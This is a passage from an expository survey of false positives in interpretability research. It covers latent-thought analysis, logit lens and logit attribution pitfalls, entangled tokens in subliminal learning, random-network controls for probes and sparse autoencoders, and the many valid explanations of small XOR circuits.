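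Width mattered more than depth. Among models with about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer model with 768 dimensions scored 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without, while a twelve-layer model with 320 dimensions scored 72.4% with thoughts and 70.0% without. This fits the superposition account, because a wider vector has more room for node vectors that don't interfere with one another. Having less room may also explain why the narrow models hardly used their thoughts, although Rizvi-Martel and colleagues did not test this directly.

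They suggest that pre-training on text works against superposition because it rewards a model for settling on one next token. They fed Pythia-1B equal mixtures of several tokens and applied the output layer after each layer to measure how evenly it spread probability across tokens. The spread collapsed in the last layers but stayed high in a copy with random weights, and the collapse developed gradually during pre-training. But pre-training cannot be the whole explanation for the shortcut on ProsQA, because models that first learned to write out their reasoning on the puzzles still showed signs of superposition after Coconut training.

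### Intermediate results in arithmetic

Another claim is that CODI's thoughts serve as a scratchpad for intermediate results. One of Dilgren and Wiegreffe's examples, from a Coconut model, shows why this is plausible. In the problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords in 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus in 5 minutes each. When the researchers applied the output layer to the model's latent positions, the most probable tokens included 30, then 40, then 70, which are the two products and their sum. The researchers could recover a complete chain of expected steps for 65% to 93% of the arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model.

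The readout alone is weak evidence here too. Aswal and colleagues found that pause-as-thought produced expected intermediate results more often than CODI did. A GPT-2 model trained only to write out its reasoning also showed some of these results at positions where the researchers had inserted thoughts. In every model, the order of the thoughts matched the order of the steps much less closely later in the sequence.

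But this claim has causal support. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Cywiński and colleagues (2025) found that in three-step problems, the third and fifth thoughts of a CODI model based on Llama store the first two intermediate results. Patching confirmed that the model needs these values. However, latent reasoning improved accuracy only modestly. A model trained to answer in all three ways scored 41.6% with latent thoughts and 36.7% without them. In Dilgren and Wiegreffe's own replication, latent thoughts lowered accuracy by 2.4 points.

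The intermediate results support step-by-step calculation rather than a search through alternatives. In Carmen's problem, 30 and 40 are both parts of the correct solution. Two high logits at a latent position could likewise correspond to two necessary steps, so counting the peaks would not show that the model was computing rival answers.

### Larger models

Most of this evidence comes from small models with six latent thoughts. Larger models might learn to use their thoughts differently, especially on problems they cannot solve in a single pass. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined a larger model, QwQ-32B, but it had no training in latent reasoning. They used Soft Thinking, which feeds back a probability-weighted average of token vectors. These averages were usually so close to a single token's vector that replacing them with that vector hardly changed the model's internal states.

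Soft Thinking's failure to track several candidate answers at once is weak evidence about whether a large model trained with latent thoughts from the beginning would do so. To test such a model, researchers would first need a task on which removing or swapping the latent thoughts changes the answers, and a control model of the same size trained the same way but without recurrence.

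## Similar false positives in other interpretability methods

Other areas of interpretability research use controls similar to those Aswal and colleagues applied to latent thoughts. Researchers read tokens from a model's middle layers, link two tokens because their logits rise together, and look for learned structure with tools that can also find structure in untrained networks. All three practices have produced false positives, but only some of those false positives have the same cause as a spurious peak.

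### Reading tokens from the middle layers

At every position in the text, a transformer keeps a running state, the residual stream. Each component, such as an MLP layer or one of the heads that make up an attention layer, adds its output to this state. If e is the embedding of the token and c₁ to cₙ are the outputs of the components, the final state is

s = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ.

The model rescales this state and compares it with a separate output vector for each token. Leaving out some details of the rescaling, the logit of token j is

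uⱼ · s / σ,

where uⱼ is the token's output vector and σ is the rescaling factor. The logit lens replaces s with the state after an earlier layer. Direct logit attribution replaces it with the output of a single component, so component i gets a score of uⱼ · cᵢ / σ for token j. These scores and the embedding's own score add up to the full logit.

Both methods assume that an intermediate vector is already in the output layer's format. Suppose the output vectors for Paris and Rome are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A middle layer might store Paris as (0, 1), and a later layer might add (1, −1) to convert it to (1, 0). At the middle layer, the logit lens would show Rome, although the model is about to answer Paris. The tuned lens, which Barez and colleagues also cover in their survey, learns a separate conversion for each layer to reduce this problem.

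Even when a state is readable, its effect may differ from what its top token suggests. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that lets people without a research background use the logit lens and activation patching. In its demonstration, the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" has France as its top token and Paris as its third. Copying this state into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" changed the model's answer from Rome to Paris. The lens correctly showed that the state was related to France and Paris, but the ranking did not predict which of them the model would produce. This is one example chosen to introduce a tool, so it doesn't show how often the ranking misleads.

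Lincroft and colleagues also note that later layers may overwrite a top token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token. In a workshop they held before building the tool, a participant gave a model the pairs man and woman, king and queen, and actor and actress, followed by "pilot". "Steward" ranked highly in several middle layers, but the final answer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The "steward" result could be a trace of a gender stereotype, or it could arise because pilots and stewards appear in the same texts. One control, which needs only forward passes, would be to put pairs unrelated to gender before "pilot" and check whether "steward" still appears.

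Nine of the ten people who completed the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour in their own prompts, so a single such finding is weak evidence of a mechanism.

### A contribution that later layers erase

Direct logit attribution can also mislead when the format is not the problem. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (Dao, Lau and colleagues, 2023) describes such a case in gelu-4l, a small four-layer transformer. One attention head in the first layer writes a vector into the residual stream, and heads in the third layer remove most of it.

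To track the vector, Dao and colleagues measured how much of it was present in a later state. For a state a and the head's output b, they calculated

a · b / |b|²,

which is 1 if the state contains the whole vector and 0 if it contains none of it. Across 300 texts, the typical value was about 1 from the first layer until the end of the second, then dropped to about 0 in the third. Six attention heads did most of the removal. The median of their combined contribution was −0.903, so they cancelled roughly 90% of what the first head had written.

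These six heads might have written the opposite vector for unrelated reasons. To check, the researchers subtracted the first head's output from the content that the third-layer heads copy, and left it in place for every other component. The removal then largely stopped, so the later heads were responding to the first head's output.

Dao and colleagues then looked for prompts on which direct logit attribution would give a false impression. They chose four on which the first head appeared to help the model prefer its top token to the runner-up:

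| Prompt | Top token | Runner-up | Difference in final logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
| The start of a Python class, ending in "def" | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

One early head's attribution scores on prompts about cupboards, universities, Python and churches stayed the same when the researchers replaced the prompts with unrelated text of the same length. In the same control, the scores of the highest-scoring head for each prompt changed a lot. The early head's output therefore does not depend on the words in the prompt, and its scores are not evidence that it stores knowledge about these subjects. It resembles a head that tracks position in the text, although its function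 is not entirely clear.

The control shows that the head does not recognise the prompt, but a constant output could still favour one token over another. The erasure shows that most of this constant output never reaches the final logits. Over about 30,000 positions in ordinary training text, the first head's attribution score had a correlation of −0.716 with the score of the part of the six heads' output that depends on it. For the six heads' whole output, the correlation was only −0.159, probably because these heads also have other functions.

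If the first head adds 1.0 to a logit difference and the later heads subtract 0.9 in response, their scores of 1.0 and −0.9 correctly add up to the total of 0.1. But deleting the first head would lower the logit difference by only 0.1, because the later heads would no longer subtract 0.9, so it is a mistake to treat 1.0 as the head's total effect. Self-repair produces the same gap between attribution and ablation, so an analyst can't tell from the size of the gap alone whether later components replaced a useful contribution after the ablation or were already removing an unwanted one before it.

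The researchers searched for misleading prompts in one small model, so their result does not show how common the problem is. But it gives a reason to distrust high attribution scores in early layers, because many later components can still undo what a head has written.

### Numbers that seemed tied to animals

A raised logit can be real and reach the output without being specific to its apparent cause. This became an issue in research on *subliminal learning*, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on these lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned owls.

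Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed an explanation based on logits in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but only a few thousand dimensions in its internal state, so the output vectors of different tokens have to overlap. If "owl" overlaps with "087", anything that raises the logit of one also raises the logit of the other. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled. On their account, a model that favors owls writes "087" slightly more often, and training a model to write "087" more often also makes it more likely to name owls.

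To find entangled numbers, researchers told a model to love an animal, asked for its favourite animal, and looked for the numbers to which it gave the highest probabilities. These probabilities are small, but the training lists contain about 30,000 examples, so even a slight preference can be detectable.

They also have evidence beyond these secondary peaks. When they told Qwen-2.5 7B, an open model, that it loved the number 23, the probability that it would name cats as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompts like this worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs or lions.

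Zur and colleagues also counted how often each animal's entangled numbers appeared in the lists from the original study. For most animals, these numbers appeared more often in that animal's lists than in the lists for other animals. In an experiment with GPT-4.1 nano, they let the first model write only tokens with a probability above 5%, and the success rate for owls fell from 60% to about 28%. They concluded that unlikely tokens contribute to the transfer but do not fully explain it.

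A later forum post, *Was it owl a dream*, re-examined data published by Zur and colleagues on how much each number's logit changed when the prompt told the model to love one of ten animals. The changes depended mostly on the animal. For peacocks, the logits of the most affected numbers all rose by about 9, while for octopuses even the largest change was −0.06. The numbers selected as entangled were the upper end of a cluster whose logits had moved together.

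Softmax depends only on differences between logits. If every number's logit rises by 9, each number becomes about 8,100 times as probable relative to a word whose logit has not changed, but the numbers' probabilities relative to each other stay the same. A model writing a list of numbers would therefore choose the same ones as before. The relevant baseline for "087" is the change in other numbers' logits, not its own logit under a neutral prompt. Octopuses could likewise have an entangled number even though every number's logit fell, if one number's logit fell much less than the rest.

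Some number will always come out highest. The largest of 1,000 random draws from a normal distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. An analyst can separate a real pairing from this selection effect by choosing the number on one set of prompts and measuring its lead over the other numbers on a new set.

The post also applies the logit lens to Llama 3.2 1B. For each animal, the analyst measured how quickly the difference between the animal prompt and the neutral prompt grew from layer to layer, both for the animal's name and for the five most affected numbers. The average slope was 0.18 for the names and 0.03 for the numbers. The analyst concluded that the model does not process the numbers along with the animals.

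The slopes are weak evidence against entanglement. If loving an animal moved the state purely along that animal's output vector, a number's slope would depend on how much its output vector overlapped with the animal's. For vectors of equal length, a slope one sixth as steep as the animal's corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.17, a modest but real overlap. It would be more useful to compare the slopes with those of unselected numbers. The post also assumes that Llama's 1B and 8B versions have the same entangled numbers. The analyst describes the work as one night's research and calls it inconclusive.

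The count of numbers in the training lists is harder to dismiss, because it compares how often an animal's numbers appear in its own lists with how often they appear in other animals' lists. A general rise in all numbers would not produce a difference. But the count does not show that these numbers cause the transfer. In the forum discussion of *It's Owl in the Numbers*, one reader pointed to an earlier experiment in which Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers in the lists. Shuffling drastically reduced the transfer, even though it left each number's overall frequency unchanged. The order and combination of numbers seem to matter more than how often each one appears.

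Readers also questioned the role of overlapping output vectors. One noted that Zur and colleagues had not measured how similar the vectors for "owl" and "087" are. Another pointed out that random vectors in thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, so a shortage of dimensions does not by itself force two particular tokens to overlap substantially. A real link between the two tokens could have another origin. A reader responding to the re-examination suggested that "087" is "OWL" spelled with digits that look like letters, as people sometimes write online.

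Later research supports a limited version of the original claim. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* reports that transfer does not need entangled tokens and depends on a few positions where models with different preferences would choose different tokens. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that entanglement has a causal effect in the number-list setting, but not the dominant one. In one experiment, the researchers kept the rest of a trained model fixed and swapped in output vectors with known amounts of overlap. Vectors without overlap transferred nothing, and logits tended to rise more with greater overlap (rank correlation 0.73 over 27 vectors).

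*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (2026) distinguishes four things that a link between an animal and a number can mean: the number changes the model's answers, the two output vectors are similar, the link can be read from a hidden state, or that hidden state controls the answer. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The study also found an apparent reversal of the effect in two Qwen models. The reversal came from mixing numbers with different token counts, and it disappeared when the researchers compared numbers with the same token count.

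### Structure in networks that have learned nothing

Saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that appear to matter most to a classifier, were an early source of false positives. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones and found that some saliency methods still produced plausible maps. Randomizing the weights erases what a classifier has learned, so a map that looks the same afterward can't explain what the classifier learned.

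The following year, Hewitt and Liang proposed *control tasks* for probes. A researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, such as 7 for "cat" and 2 for "table", and trains the probe to recover it. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. If a probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 95% on arbitrary labels, the 97% is little evidence that the network represents grammar.

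*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many points in the brain without accounting for those that would pass by chance. Selecting the most affected of many number tokens carries the same risk.

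A correction for multiple comparisons removes that kind of error, but not all such findings come from chance. A probe may reliably recover information that was present before any learning took place. To test for this, the paper compares a trained network with B copies whose weights are random. The p-value is

(1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

The test doesn't require many copies. With 20, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper uses 100 in each of three experiments on BERT and Pythia-160M, two older language models:

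| Information recovered by the probe | Model | Control | Layers that beat the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | All weights random | None |
| Part of speech | BERT | All weights random | Middle layers |
| Latitude and longitude of a place | Pythia-160M | Random layers, trained embeddings | Final layers |

For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, which an ordinary analysis would have reported as success. But probes on random networks did well enough that the difference was not statistically significant. The probe received an average over all the words in a review. Random layers can preserve traces of which words a review contains, and words such as "terrible" indicate its tone. BERT may still process sentiment in a way that random networks don't, but the probe's accuracy is not evidence that it does.

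The geography result shows why the choice of control matters. Pythia's trained embeddings already predicted locations with an R² of about 0.45. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 0.38, while the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones at first and clearly better by the end. Because the control kept the trained embeddings, it tested what the layers add rather than whether the model had learned any geography, which a control with random embeddings would have tested.

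Darade and Thorat's probes on untrained networks, described earlier, are a similar example. A probe can also succeed because of a flaw in its labels. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted errors into a language model's written reasoning and used probes to predict whether the model would ignore, correct or follow each error. They first assigned the labels with a rule that looked for words such as "wait", and the probes were 99.9% accurate. But some of the inserted errors contained those words, so the labels partly reflected the type of error. When another language model assigned the labels instead, accuracy on the same hidden states fell to 75.0%.

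The remaining accuracy was well above that of always guessing the most common outcome. The probes could read the information, but when Jia and Mu pushed the model's states in the directions the probes had found, most of the behaviour did not change. Pushing in a single direction failed to switch the type of behaviour in all 11,556 attempts, at every layer and strength they tested. Pushing in eight directions together changed about a quarter of the cases in which the model had followed the error.

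### Features from untrained transformers

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find structure in a model's internal states without specifying in advance what to look for. An autoencoder learns to reconstruct these states from a large set of features, only a few of which may be active at once. Researchers usually ask a language model to describe each feature from examples of text that activate it, then test whether the description helps a language model pick out other text that activates the feature. A high score suggests that the feature has a clear meaning, but it does not show that the original model uses it.

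Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on altered versions of the same models:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Weights before any training | Whether the features need training at all |
| All weights replaced by noise of the same average and variance | The same, with weights of realistic size |
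| All weights except the embeddings and output vectors replaced by noise | Whether the features need trained layers |
| Trained model that receives a new random vector each time a token appears | Whether the score can detect a lack of structure |

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. Only the version with a new random vector for every token scored close to chance. The score can therefore detect unstructured input, but it is not a reliable way to tell whether a model has learned anything. The gap between trained and random weights was clearer in the smallest models, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found that the scores distinguished the two.

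The features from random networks may be real. Heap and colleagues suggest that language already has a sparse structure, since most words are absent from most texts, and that random layers largely preserve it. A feature that is active only for the word "serendipitous" may describe a random network accurately, but it would be a mistake to present it as something the network had learned.

Heap and colleagues did find one difference between trained and random networks, in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if these features represented more abstract concepts. In random models, most features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high spread is not enough by itself to show learning, because the version with new random vectors also had one. A better sign is a feature that responds to many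 different tokens and still has a description that predicts when it will be active.

### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Randomised controls can show that a finding does not depend on training, but they can't be used to choose between two explanations of a network that has clearly learned its task. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* shows how large this problem can be in a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

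The researchers first listed every part of the network that gives the right answers on its own. They found 85 such circuits, with an average of 535.8 ways to assign logical operations to the neurons in each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and swapped values between runs to find neurons that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms passed this causal test perfectly, at a total of 159 combinations of locations.

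The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that began with algorithms. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, though the effect levelled off after four functions. Large models also use the same neurons for many tasks, which might make them less ambiguous than their size suggests.

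The totals include some differences that hardly matter. In one published example, two early neurons compute "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". One explanation is that a later neuron computes OR of these values, and another is that it copies the first. The explanations disagree only when the first value is 0 and the second is 1, which never happens because if neither input is 1, they are not both 1. Running the intact network on more inputs therefore cannot distinguish the explanations. A researcher would have to force the early neurons into a combination that the network does not produce.

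*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a simpler example of how such interventions help. Suppose a network copies its input X to two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting just one of the neurons doesn't change the output, so an analyst could explain the network with A alone, B alone or both. Preferring the smallest explanation would still leave a tie between A and B. If the analyst sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation with B alone predicts 0. The same test on B rules out the explanation with A alone, so only the one with both neurons remains.

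### How these errors compare with a spurious peak

The peaks at 2x and 2y in the modular network appear in its final logits, so they don't come from reading an intermediate state in the wrong format, and there are no later layers to erase them. Direct logit attribution could still mislead when applied to a single neuron, because neurons with other phases cancel most of what that neuron adds to the logits of wrong answers. As in gelu-4l, the score accurately measures the neuron's own contribution but is a poor guide to the total.

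The closest match is an error caused by using the wrong baseline. The peak at 10 seems to need its own mechanism when an analyst compares it with a flat background, but the right baseline is the peak that addition alone produces. In the owl case, the correct baseline is the average change over all numbers, and subtracting it removes most of the effect. In the modular network, subtracting the average over wrong answers would leave the peak at 10 in place, because its cause acts specifically on 2x and 2y.

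Comparison with a randomised network exposes many weak probing results, but it would be the wrong control for this peak. Before training, a neuron's output phase has no relation to its input phase, so the waves at 2x, 2y and x + y should all average out. Training aligns the phases, which produces the spurious peaks along with the correct one. An analyst who found no peak at 10 in an untrained copy might therefore wrongly conclude that the trained network had learned to double its inputs. A network trained with separate weights for x and y is a better control because it learns to add without producing the spurious peaks.

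The modular network can also be explained in more than one way, but not always in the same sense as the XOR network. No experiment could favour three waves over one weakened wave as a description of its logits, because the two are the same equation. But direct addition and the midpoint rule are different procedures, so an intervention can distinguish between them.
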